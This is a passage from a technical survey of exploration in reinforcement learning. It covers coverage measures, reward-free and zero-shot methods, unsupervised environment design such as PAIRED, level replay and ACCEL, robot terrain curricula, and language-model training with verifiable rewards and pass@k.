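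The agent adjusts its policy after every episode, and its final exploration policy is an average of all the policies it has used. The rewards push it towards μ* because 1/μ is the slope of log μ. The constant c keeps the rewards finite and stops combinations that the agent can hardly ever reach from dominating. This method runs once and reuses its data throughout, whereas earlier methods restarted a learning algorithm many times with different rewards.

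The reward shrinks as 1/N. Kolter and Ng had found that this may be too fast for a novelty bonus added to a task reward, but here the agent has no task reward to draw it away from exploring.

### State spaces too large to count

A bound that grows with S² is useless to an agent that learns from camera images. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose a measure that need not grow with the number of states. They call it *L1-coverage*. For a mixture p of policies, it is the largest value, over all policies π, of

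the average of d_π/(d_p + c·d_π) over the states and actions that π visits

Here d_π and d_p are how often π and the mixture visit a state and take an action there at a given step. The small constant c prevents any ratio from exceeding 1/c. A lower value means better coverage, and the lowest value any mixture can reach is the environment's *coverability*.

Averaging the ratio over π's visits stops rare events from dominating. Suppose each of 1,000 policies has a private room that it enters in one episode in 1,000, and otherwise goes to a common room. An even mixture of the policies enters each private room once in a million episodes, so the largest ratio is 1,000. The average ratio is only about 2, because each policy spends little time in its private room. The average seems more sensible, because an agent that knows nothing about a room it enters once in 1,000 episodes can lose very little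 there.

Amortila and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the inequality that related target error to training error. If an agent's error on any situation lies between 0 and B, then for every policy π

average error under π ≤ 2√(L × mean squared error in the data) + L·c·B

where L is the L1-coverage of the mixture that produced the data. With L = 4, a mean squared error of 0.0001 and a negligible c, no policy can meet an average error above 0.04.

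Coverability handles images well because it depends only on relative frequencies. Suppose a robot moves among 1,000 rooms, and in each room its camera shows a random picture from a million unique to that room, so it could receive a billion different pictures. No policy can influence which picture appears once the robot is in a room, so the picture's frequency within the room cancels from the ratio. Coverability is therefore at most the number of rooms times the number of actions, or 4,000 with four actions.

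The same cancellation helps with the noisy television. Suppose a flat has 99 ordinary places and a corner with a television, which shows one of 901 channels at random. If each channel counts as a separate state, an agent that spreads its visits evenly over states will spend 90 per cent of its time in front of the television. Good L1-coverage requires only about 1 per cent. However, if the agent can choose the channel, policies can differ in how often they visit each one, and the agent again needs time to cover them all.

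When the environment is known, the agent can build its mixture much as Hazan and colleagues do. It repeatedly finds the policy that maximizes a reward that is high where earlier policies have rarely been, then gives all the policies equal weight. When the environment is unknown, the agent fits a model to its data, finds a good mixture for that model, acts according to it and refits the model. Either the mixture also covers the real environment well, or the new data show where the model is wrong.

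The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. A second algorithm does not need this assumption but requires others about the functions the agent can represent. For the first algorithm, the bound on the number of episodes contains a factor of H⁸, where H is the number of steps per episode. With ten steps, this factor is 100 million. Amortila and colleagues expect better analysis to reduce it.

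They tested L1-coverage on the car that has to rock its way out of a valley, using the same learning method to optimise each objective. Over ten runs, the L1-coverage mixture explored both hills and reached about twice as many distinct states as the maximum-entropy mixture. The maximum-entropy mixture still had higher entropy, which is possible because entropy also depends on how evenly an agent divides its time among the states it visits. An agent that divides its time equally among 50 states has an entropy of 3.9 in natural logarithms, while one that visits 100 states but spends half its time in one of them has an entropy of at most 3.0. A result from one small problem doesn't establish which objective is better in general, but it shows that higher entropy doesn't always mean wider exploration.

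### Tests on simulated and real robots

In 2021, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues released the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) to test exploration without a reward. An agent practised with a simulated body (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or an arm) for up to two million steps. It then had 100,000 more steps to learn a task with a reward. The team tested eight methods, including ICM, RND and disagreement between models, on 12 tasks. The methods made progress but did not solve the benchmark, and longer practice did not reliably improve results.

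URLB let agents learn from new experience after the reward arrived, so it did not test whether their exploration data were enough. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in ExORL. They collected data without a reward, added rewards afterwards and trained an agent on the fixed dataset. Algorithms designed for fixed data usually keep an agent close to the behaviour in the data, because its estimates are unreliable elsewhere. With exploratory data, algorithms without this precaution matched or beat the specialised ones. One would expect this if wide coverage leaves fewer places where the estimates are unreliable.

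More recent work also tries to remove the planning phase. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, the agent must produce a policy for a new task without any further planning or learning. Researchers call large models of this kind behaviour foundation models. A common design, the *forward-backward representation*, relies on the fact that a policy's return is the sum of its visits to each state multiplied by the reward there:

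1. Before the reward is known, the agent learns a family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers z, and two networks, F and B. The product F(s,a,z)·B(s′) estimates how often policy z will visit state s′ after taking action a in state s.
2. When the reward arrives, the agent averages B(s′) over a sample of states, weighting each by its reward. The result is the z for this task.
3. The product F(s,a,z)·z now estimates the return from each action, and the agent follows policy z immediately.

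The accuracy of the estimates depends on the data, which until recently researchers mostly collected with a separate exploration method. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, use the representation itself to decide what to explore. Their agent looks for the z whose predicted returns are most uncertain, then acts on it to collect data. In their experiments, it needed considerably less data than agents that used other exploration methods.

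*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies maximum-entropy exploration to four-legged robots. Its method, FB-MEBE, needs no outside data, whereas some earlier work on legged robots used recordings of motion to guide both learning and exploration. In simulation, FB-MEBE performed better on later tasks than other exploration methods. The resulting policies produced smooth movement and also worked on a real robot without further training. The method's inventors reported these results themselves, as Armengol Urpí and colleagues did for their own method.

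Zero-shot methods normally assume that the agent receives the reward function, or at least examples of it. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, consider an agent that must find the reward by trial and error after training. They treat this as a bandit problem in which each arm is a policy the agent already has. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the agent needs to learn only the weights. It keeps a matrix that records its uncertainty about them, and explores to shrink the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how uncertain it is in each direction. As in UCB, it can then favour policies that might yield high reward. The earlier exploration still determines which policies are available.

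### Effort on states that never matter

An agent that prepares for every possible reward will spend much of its time on states that no test ever uses. In the example with 1,000 states, if a developer could rule out 900 and keep the agent among the rest, the number of episodes needed to prepare for any reward would fall from the order of 10¹¹ to 10⁹. The developer must be sure that no test will need the excluded states, because the agent will have no data about them.

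A state's significance depends only on how easily an agent can reach it, so calling a state significant does not solve this problem. Every corner of an empty car park is significant because a robot can easily reach it, even if nobody will ever give the robot a job there.

### The same environment at test time

All the reward-free guarantees assume that actions have the same effects in the test as they had during exploration. Small differences in those effects change returns only slightly. If at most one transition in 1,000 differs at each step, at most 1 per cent of ten-step episodes are affected. Each affected episode can gain or lose at most 10 points, so the average return of any policy changes by at most 0.1. This may partly explain how policies trained in simulation can work on a real robot.

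A larger difference in one place can make the data misleading. Suppose an agent has learned every correct action in both corridors, and the observer then swaps the two actions at one step of the right corridor. Whenever the reward is in the right room, the agent takes the wrong action at that step and the episode ends. More exploration before the swap would only have made the agent more certain of the old action.

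## Training for environments not yet seen, from 2018

An agent that has learned one environment perfectly can fail when a single action in it changes. Designers can guard against this by training the agent in many versions of the environment, so that memorising one is not enough. From about 2018, researchers increasingly tested agents on versions held back from training.

Theorists call such a family of environments a *contextual MDP*. Its members share the same states and actions, but each has a *context*, such as a map or a level, which stays fixed for a whole episode and can change the starting point, the rewards or the effects of actions. The agent trains on some contexts, and the observer tests it on others from the same source without letting it practise on them first.

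The standard case is Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the levels. An agent usually trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps, and the observer then scores it on levels from the game's full range. If each level counts as a separate situation, the coverage ratio is infinite, because nearly all the test levels are absent from training. The agent can succeed only if something it learns on the training levels carries over. It may learn more by exploring those levels more thoroughly, or its designer may be able to give it better training levels.

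### Places that one level does not require

A place that an agent has no reason to visit on one level may lie on the best route through another. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) demonstrate this in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with a grid of 25 squares. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and the goal is in an adjacent corner. The best route takes four steps and touches only five squares. The agent earns 2 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.04 for every other step. In the test, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight steps away.

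The team compared epsilon-greedy exploration with a version of UCB that favours actions the agent has rarely tried in a given square. Both agents quickly found the best route in training. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the UCB agent also reliably learned the best route from the new corner, while the epsilon-greedy agent did worse and its results varied widely. The researchers reported each method's results at the setting with the best test score, an advantage both methods shared. Neither agent used a neural network, so the difference must come from the data they gathered.

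The same thing can happen within an episode. In Bigfish, one of the Procgen games, the agent eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. On a new level, a mistake can take the agent to a position it never reached on its best route through the training levels. An agent that explored such positions in training has a better chance of recovering.

### Uncertainty about which level it is

Exploring many levels at once brings back a form of the noisy-television problem. Two levels may look the same at first but give different rewards, so an agent that cannot tell them apart will never predict its return exactly, however long it trains.

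Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), proposed by Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, separates uncertainty that more data can remove from uncertainty that it can't. The agent trains several predictors, each of which estimates the range of possible returns for every action as a list of quantiles (a low outcome, a middling one and so on). If the predictors give different estimates for the same quantile, the agent probably lacks data. If they give similar estimates but the quantiles are far apart, the spread probably comes from chance or from the unknown level.

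The following example has two predictors and two quantiles. Each kind of uncertainty is a variance.

| Action | First predictor | Second predictor | Variance between predictors | Variance between outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 2 and 4 | 6 and 8 | 4 | 1 |

Both actions have an average predicted return of 5. An agent seeking the highest total uncertainty would choose A, where it is 25, compared with 5 for B, and would learn nothing new. An EDE agent adds a multiple of the standard deviation across its predictors to the expected return, so it chooses B. EDE also runs several copies of the agent at once, each with a different multiple, so that some keep exploring after others have settled on a good policy.

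On Procgen, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier method that chooses actions from estimated values. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, was more than twice QR-DQN's. Its mean score was about the same as that of IDAAC, the strongest method that learns a policy directly. The researchers tuned EDE only on the game Bigfish. Two methods that use total uncertainty to guide exploration do well on Atari games but scored lower on Procgen than a basic agent that used neither.

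These scores do not show how much of the gain came from knowledge of places the agent did not need to visit to complete the training levels. Better exploration also helps an agent learn its training levels faster, and an agent that has learned them better tends to do better on new ones. Some of the benefit must come from faster learning, because EDE also helped in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode and has no held-out levels. When Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu changed only the Rainbow agent's exploration method, its Crafter score rose from 4.3 to 11.7 per cent.

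### Reachable and unreachable levels

The agent could have walked to the new corner in the 25-square grid during training. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call a state *reachable* if some policy has a chance of encountering it in training, and call a context reachable if it starts in such a state. More exploration helps with reachable contexts because the agent can practise from the state in which the test will start. A maze with a new layout is unreachable because nothing the agent does in the old mazes will move a wall.

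Weltevrede and colleagues use four tiny levels to explain how exploration could also help with unreachable contexts. Each level is a cross with the goal at its centre, and each has a different starting arm and background colour. An agent that sees only the best routes finds each colour paired with one correct action, such as blue with "down". It can get a perfect score by memorising these pairs, but that will not help it on a white background.

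If the agent also visits the other arms of each cross, it finds that every action is correct somewhere on a blue background. It therefore can't choose an action by colour and has to use its position. In 100 runs, a standard agent learned all four levels but failed on the white level, while an agent that trained from all the arms could solve it. The extra states work like data augmentation, in which researchers train an image classifier on flipped or recoloured copies of images so that it learns to ignore such differences.

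### Extra states with inaccurate values

Extra states can also mislead an agent. Many agents learn the value of an action from the reward it brings plus their own estimate of the next state's value. When an agent leaves its usual route, it may have rarely visited the next state, so it learns from a guess. Weltevrede and colleagues looked for this effect in Four Rooms, a grid world in which the doorways, goal and starting position vary between levels. When they added some random moves to a value-learning agent's data, its training score hardly changed and its test score rose slightly, but its value estimates became less accurate on average across the training levels.

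Their method, Explore-Go, aims to provide the extra states with accurate values:

1. At the start of each training episode, the agent ignores the reward and explores for a random number of steps, up to a fixed limit.
2. It treats the state it has reached as the start of a new episode, and clears any memory of how it got there.
3. It then pursues the task as usual, and learns only from this second part.

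The agent starts from many places and tries to solve the task from each, so it observes the reward its own policy gets there. The name Explore-Go reverses that of Go-Explore.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 Four Rooms levels and tested them on 200 unreachable ones, in which the combination of doorways and goal was new. Explore-Go improved the test scores of two learning algorithms, even though the exploratory steps counted towards the training budget and the main agent learned nothing from them. The researchers also tested the part of EDE that keeps some copies of the agent exploring throughout training. This method explored a larger share of the states than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on the test levels. Explore-Go also improved test scores in a first-person maze.

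These results suggest that broader data help less if the agent learns inaccurate values from them. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not prove that accuracy made the difference. Most of their tasks involve reaching a particular place, which probably suits a method that varies the starting point. The method might help less with tasks that depend on a long sequence of earlier events.

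### Random training environments

Thorough exploration cannot make up for training levels that leave out what the test requires. One way to choose the levels is *domain randomisation*, in which the designer lists the features that may vary and draws a random value for each at the start of every episode. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that picks objects from a warehouse bin. The developer may not know how the objects will usually lie, but can let a simulator place them at random.

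The method has worked in practice, but independent random choices rarely produce structure. Suppose a room is ten squares wide and each square contains a block with probability one quarter. The chance that a given row forms a wall with exactly one gap is about 1 in 35,000. The training distribution includes such walls, but an agent could train for thousands of episodes without having to find its way round one.

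An alternative is to let an adversary build the environments that give the agent the lowest return. However, the adversary can wall off the goal, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. Dennis and colleagues looked for environments that are difficult but solvable by measuring regret.

### Average return, worst return and worst regret

Suppose an agent must choose between policies P and Q without knowing whether it will face environment A, B or C. The best possible return is what the agent could get if it knew which environment it was in.

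| Environment | Best possible return | Return of P | Return of Q | Regret of P | Regret of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average return | | 3.3 | 3 | | |
| Worst case | | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Domain randomisation weights the three environments equally, which favours P. Worst-case return cannot separate the policies, because no policy can earn anything in C. Worst-case regret is unaffected by C and favours Q, whose return is never more than 3 points below the best possible, while P's can be 4 points below.

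Dennis and colleagues connect these choices to rules that decision theorists had proposed for when probabilities are unknown. Equal weights follow Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, worst-case return follows Wald's maximin rule, and worst-case regret follows Savage's *minimax regret*. No one rule suits every purpose. Choosing Q loses a third of a point on average if the environments are equally likely, but choosing P earns nothing if the test consists entirely of B.

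The case for minimax regret is stronger when success and failure have clearly different returns. Suppose successes score 9 to 10 points, failures score 0 to 1, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret never exceeds 1. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least 8 there, so minimax regret will not choose it. Dennis and colleagues prove that this holds whenever returns vary less among successes, and among failures, than the gap between the two. Maximizing average return can still select a policy that fails in one environment out of 100, because slightly higher scores in the others can make up for the failure.

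### A teacher rewarded for regret

In *unsupervised environment design*, a second program, called the teacher, chooses the features of each training environment in response to how well the agent, called the student, is doing. Dennis and colleagues named their version PAIRED. It adds a second student, the antagonist, whose score serves as an estimate of the best possible return:

1. The teacher sets the features of an environment, such as the positions of the walls.
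2. The student and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates the student's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the student learns to reduce it.

The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both students fail, and it is rewarded for an easy maze only until the student can solve it too. This reward pushes the teacher to produce harder mazes as the student improves. According to Dennis and colleagues, students trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar environments than those trained with domain randomisation or with an adversary that minimised their return.

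In theory, if the players reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy, the student's policy has the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) derives a version of this result from the minimax theorem. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also minimizes a player's worst-case loss.

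The P and Q example shows why the condition matters. If the student uses P, a teacher with access to the best possible returns will choose B, where regret is 4. Practice in B shifts the student toward Q. The teacher then switches to A, where Q's regret is 3, and practice there shifts the student back toward P. This cycle can repeat indefinitely.

An equilibrium exists only if both sides mix their choices. The student uses P in 20 per cent of episodes and Q in the rest, while the teacher chooses A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. The student's expected regret is then 2.4 in both A and B, which is lower than either policy can guarantee alone. Neither side can gain by changing its proportions. But the theorem does not show that ordinary training will find this equilibrium, and it covers only the environments the teacher can build.

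### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED's teacher has to learn how to build levels, and it adapts slowly when the student changes. Prioritized Level Replay avoids this by selecting from randomly generated levels. It stores the ones that seem most useful for learning, and in each episode the student either replays a stored level or tries a new random one.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, treat training as a game with two teachers, where one picks levels that maximise the student's regret and the other picks levels at random. If the regret-maximising teacher chooses a share p of the training levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, then at equilibrium the student's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − p) of the lowest possible. This bound is 0.1 when p is 0.95, but it rises to 1 when p is 0.5, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot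 exceed 1.

This led to a robust version in which the student trains only on the stored levels and attempts new random levels only so that the program can score them. The student learns from less data but regains the full guarantee at equilibrium. The bound describes the worst case, and random levels often do less harm. In the P and Q example, random levels can make up as much as six sevenths of the training before the student's equilibrium strategy changes, because the other teacher compensates by choosing B more often.

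In tests on mazes and a car-racing game, the robust version generalised better than the original to courses that people had designed. PAIRED often drew simple racetracks that happened to suit the antagonist, so the teacher scored highly while the student had little to learn.

ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds level editing to replay. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) describes how it starts with easy levels, stores those with high estimated regret and makes small changes to them. Repeated edits can build a complicated level that a random generator would almost never produce.

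### Errors in estimated regret

In practice, programs cannot calculate regret directly, because that requires the best policy for each level, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains. They use substitutes such as *positive value loss*, which averages the amounts by which results exceeded the student's predictions. This measure depends on the student's current policy, so it may miss a much better way of playing that the student has never tried.

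Another substitute, *maximum Monte Carlo*, is the highest return the student has achieved on a level minus the return it now predicts. It depends less on the present policy but has a similar weakness. If a level's maximum return is 10, but the student's highest return so far is 6 and it now predicts 6, the estimated regret is zero when the true regret is 4.

Luck causes the opposite error, making estimated regret too high. If a level gives 0 or 10 points with equal probability, the student learns to predict a score of 5, but its highest score is 10. Its estimated regret stays at 5, although no policy could do better on average. PAIRED's estimate has the same weakness because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the student's average.

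Even if these substitutes for true regret are biased, they may still rank levels usefully, which is all a teacher needs. The robust version of level replay used them and outperformed competing methods. But the equilibrium guarantee assumes true regret, so it does not apply to a program that ranks levels by an estimate.

### Levels the student can sometimes solve

Gilewicz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rutherford and colleagues, which found that the usual regret estimates track the student's success rate. Rutherford and colleagues proposed selecting levels by *learnability* instead. If the student succeeds on a level with probability p, the score is

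learnability = p(1 − p)

The score is zero for a level the student always or never solves, 0.09 for one it solves 90 per cent of the time, and highest, at 0.25, for one it solves half the time. A success gives the student something to imitate, and a failure shows that it can still improve. The score requires a clear definition of success but no estimate of the best possible return.

Learnability also gives some levels the wrong score. If a level hides a prize behind one of two identical doors, the student will succeed half the time however much it practises, so the level keeps the highest possible score. A level that the student solves once in 100 attempts may be what it should practise, but the student has about a 72 per cent chance of failing 32 attempts in a row, which would give the level a score of zero. Learning progress, which scores levels by how much the student's results have recently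 improved, would avoid the first mistake but not the second.

### Regret that practice cannot reduce

Even with perfect estimates, a teacher that maximises regret can stop being useful. At the equilibrium of the P and Q example, the student's regret is 2.4 in both A and B. More practice cannot lower it, because the student cannot tell the two apart. Suppose there is also an environment D, which the student recognises at once. The student earns nothing in D but could learn to earn 2 points. Its regret there is only 2, so the teacher keeps choosing A and B, and the student never learns D.

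Learning D would not hurt the student's performance elsewhere, but it would not lower the worst-case regret either, so the guarantee holds whether or not the student learns it. To get the student to learn D, a designer could wait until regret in A and B stops falling, then freeze the student's behaviour there and have the teacher maximise regret over the remaining environments. Adding some random levels would also bring D into the training data, but it would weaken the guarantee.

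### Distorted frequencies

A teacher that concentrates on difficult environments changes how often the student sees each one. This can harm the student when it has to act on how likely each environment is. Suppose A makes up 90 per cent of the target and B makes up 10 per cent. P then earns an average of 9 points, while the student's equilibrium mixture of P and Q earns 7, because the student has learned to prepare for B far more often than B will occur.

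A designer who knows the real frequencies can partly fix the problem by letting the teacher choose the features that the student can see, such as the layout of a maze, while the simulator draws the hidden ones at their real rates. If nobody knows the frequencies, changing them is not clearly a mistake. The student then gives up the two points in exchange for protection against a test in which B is common.

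### Fourteen methods on five robots

Most early comparisons of these methods used mazes and other simple two-dimensional worlds. Gilewicz and colleagues tested 14 methods on five simulated four-legged robots. They described each piece of terrain with eight numbers, such as stair height and slope steepness. Every method ran five times on each robot with the same learning algorithm. A robot succeeded if it traveled a set distance without falling.

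The table gives success rates for seven of the methods on two robots, Go1 and Barkour. The random terrain is at a quarter of full difficulty. The held-out terrain is a set of structured courses, such as staircases and trenches, that none of the methods used in training. The terrain curriculum, a common method in robotics, makes the ground harder when at least half of a group of 32 simulated robots succeed.

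| Training method | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random levels, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust level replay | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Replay by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
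| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

On random terrain, training on easy levels without selection did about as well as the best curricula, so some of the success of methods such as ACCEL may come from their easy start. On held-out terrain, the same easy training fell 7 points behind the terrain curriculum on Go1 and more than 14 behind on Barkour, a difference that a developer testing only on random terrain would have missed. Selection also helped on its own, since robust replay did better than domain randomisation on both robots while drawing from the same full range of levels.

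No method was among the best on every robot and every test. The terrain curriculum was in the leading group in 13 of 20 comparisons and ACCEL in 11. Domain randomisation over the full range was never in that group, even when the test used the same kind of terrain as its training, at full difficulty. In that test its coverage ratio was 1, but its training error was high. Go1 crossed only 19 per cent of the full-difficulty levels even with the best method. An agent that falls over almost at once on hard terrain probably learns little from it.

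Gilewicz and colleagues used one learning algorithm and a fixed training budget. Performance on the Go1 and Barkour robots was still improving when training ended, so a longer run might change how the methods rank. They also adapted several methods to their simulator, including learnability-based replay, so the results are limited evidence about the original versions. PAIRED did poorly on most robots, even though it simulated twice as many steps in order to train its antagonist as well.

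### Goals that the agent sets itself

A student can also choose its own goals within the environments it is given. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, developed a method called ULEE for agents that practise without any outside reward. The practice worlds are small grids of four or six rooms, with objects that can change one another according to hidden rules. In each world, training proceeds as follows:

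1. A separate goal-search policy moves around and collects possible goals. It earns more reward for reaching situations that the student would find difficult.
2. A neural network predicts how often the student would fail at each goal.
3. The program picks a goal at random from those with a predicted failure rate between 10 and 90 per cent.
4. The student attempts this goal over several episodes. Nobody tells it what the goal is, so it has to find out from the rewards.

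The student remembers earlier episodes and can use them to explore. ULEE therefore measures failure only in the last few episodes. If the student misses a goal at first but reaches it reliably after some practice, the goal counts as easy. A version that measured failure on the student's first attempt did worse, especially on the harder benchmarks.

Pappalardo tested the students on tasks from a set of 100,000 combinations of goals, rules and objects held back from training. Within 20 episodes, the students reached more than twice as many goals as agents that acted at random or had practised with DIAYN, the skill-diversity method. Their average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes. But on two of the three benchmarks, they earned no reward on 60 per cent of the tasks.

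The results also depended on how Pappalardo defined a goal. The students chose their own goals, but the definition determined which skills they practised. In one version, a goal was a count of each kind of object in the grid. In the other, it was an exact arrangement of the grid, including the agent's position. On a new task that required unlocking a door, students that had practised with counts averaged a return of 0.75, compared with 0.02 for those that had practised with exact arrangements. In a large empty room, the students trained on exact arrangements did better, averaging 0.53 against 0.23, though results varied widely between runs.

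The same is true of a teacher that chooses environments. Eight numbers describe the robots' terrain, and no combination of their values produces a loose object in the robots' path. If an observer tests the robots in a cluttered room, the coverage ratio is infinite whichever method chose the training levels. This is one reason some researchers argue that any fixed simulator eventually limits exploration.

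## Language models that learn from their own answers, from 2022

An agent in a simulator can encounter only what the designer made possible, while a language model can in principle write any sequence of words. But a model that trains on its own answers learns only from the ones it writes, and these depend on what it learned earlier from text written by people. To explore, it has to produce good answers that it rarely gives.

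### Sampling, checking and training

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", is an early example of the loop behind most later methods. Zelikman and colleagues published it in 2022. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, describe the usual steps:

1. The model writes several answers, with its reasoning, to each problem in a fixed set.
2. A checker scores the answers. In mathematics it can compare the final result with the known one, and in programming it can run tests.
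3. The model trains on the answers that passed, which makes it more likely to write similar ones.
4. The updated model returns to step 1.

In STaR, when a model fails a problem, it sees the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. This yields some training data on problems the model could not solve, although reasoning written to reach a known answer may be plausible without being valid.

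*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, also uses the wrong answers. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Each answer then receives a score:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation within the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38.

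If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most on the problems where the model most needs to improve. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has a 0.8 per cent chance of including a correct one.

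### Coverage as the probability of a good answer

For these models, coverage depends on p, the total probability the model already assigns to correct answers. Suppose the target contains only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the model writes them. Each correct answer is then 1/p times as frequent in the target as in the model's output, so the coverage ratio is 1/p.

Researchers usually report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. If the answers are independent, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and therefore

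pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| p | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 57% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

A test with one attempt per problem can hardly distinguish the models in the last two rows, because both almost always fail. With 1,000 attempts, the stronger model succeeds at least once 63 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for the weaker one. The weaker model would need about a million attempts to reach 63 per cent.

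A high pass@k can also come from luck. In the American mathematics competition AIME, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random from that range would have p = 0.001 and a pass@256 of 23 per cent. Guessing matters less in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

### The Coverage Principle

Before any of this, a language model goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers usually judge pre-training by *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual text). Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this average can hide what matters for later training. Let π be a policy that gives good answers and π̂ the pre-trained model. For a random question x and an answer y drawn from π, they define

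Cov_N = probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) is at least N

Cov_N is the share of good answers that the model gives at least N times less often than it should, so lower values are better. Unlike the coverage ratio, which depends only on the worst case, Cov_N depends on how common the bad cases are.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with one correct answer each. The model gives the correct answer with probability one in a hundred on 90 questions and one in a million on the other ten. The coverage ratio is a million, but Cov_1,000 is only 10 per cent. If the model writes 1,000 answers to each question and a reliable checker picks the best, it will almost certainly solve the 90 questions and almost certainly fail the other ten, so its shortfall is also 10 per cent.

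This procedure is *best-of-N sampling*, and Chen, Huang and colleagues prove a general version of the result. With a number of attempts proportional to N, the model's reward falls short of π's by an amount of the same order as Cov_N. They describe good coverage as necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. It can be necessary only if success requires giving π's answers, since a model may otherwise succeed with correct answers that π never gives. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

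To see how cross-entropy can be misleading, suppose model A gives the correct answer with probability 0.25 on every question. Model B gives it with probability 1 on nine questions in ten, but with probability only 0.0001 on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Solved in one attempt | 25% | 90% |
| Solved in 100 attempts | about 100% | 90.1% |
| Cov_100 | 0% | 10% |

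Model B has the lower loss and does better with one attempt, but model A does better with 100 attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. The models' predictions kept getting closer to the data on average, but their coverage sometimes got worse.

Long answers cause another problem, because the loss on a whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens and so tends to grow with length. Let D be the model's loss minus the lowest loss possible. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that Cov_N is at most D/log(N/e), which suggests that reducing Cov_N to ε requires roughly exp(D/ε) attempts. With D = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 500 million attempts. If the answers were twice as long and D rose to 4, it would be about 2 × 10¹⁷. In the experiments, D grew in proportion to length, but coverage did not get worse and best-of-N sampling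 still worked.

Whenever a model gives a training example only 1/N of its true probability, its total log-likelihood falls by log N relative to the true distribution. A model that did this often could not be the one that fits the data best. Chen, Huang and colleagues use this argument to derive a bound on Cov_N that does not explicitly depend on the length of the answers. The bound assumes that one of the models under consideration matches the data exactly. The data must also contain good answers to the kind of task on which the observer will test the model, so the guarantee does not extend to tasks missing from the pre-training text.

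### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

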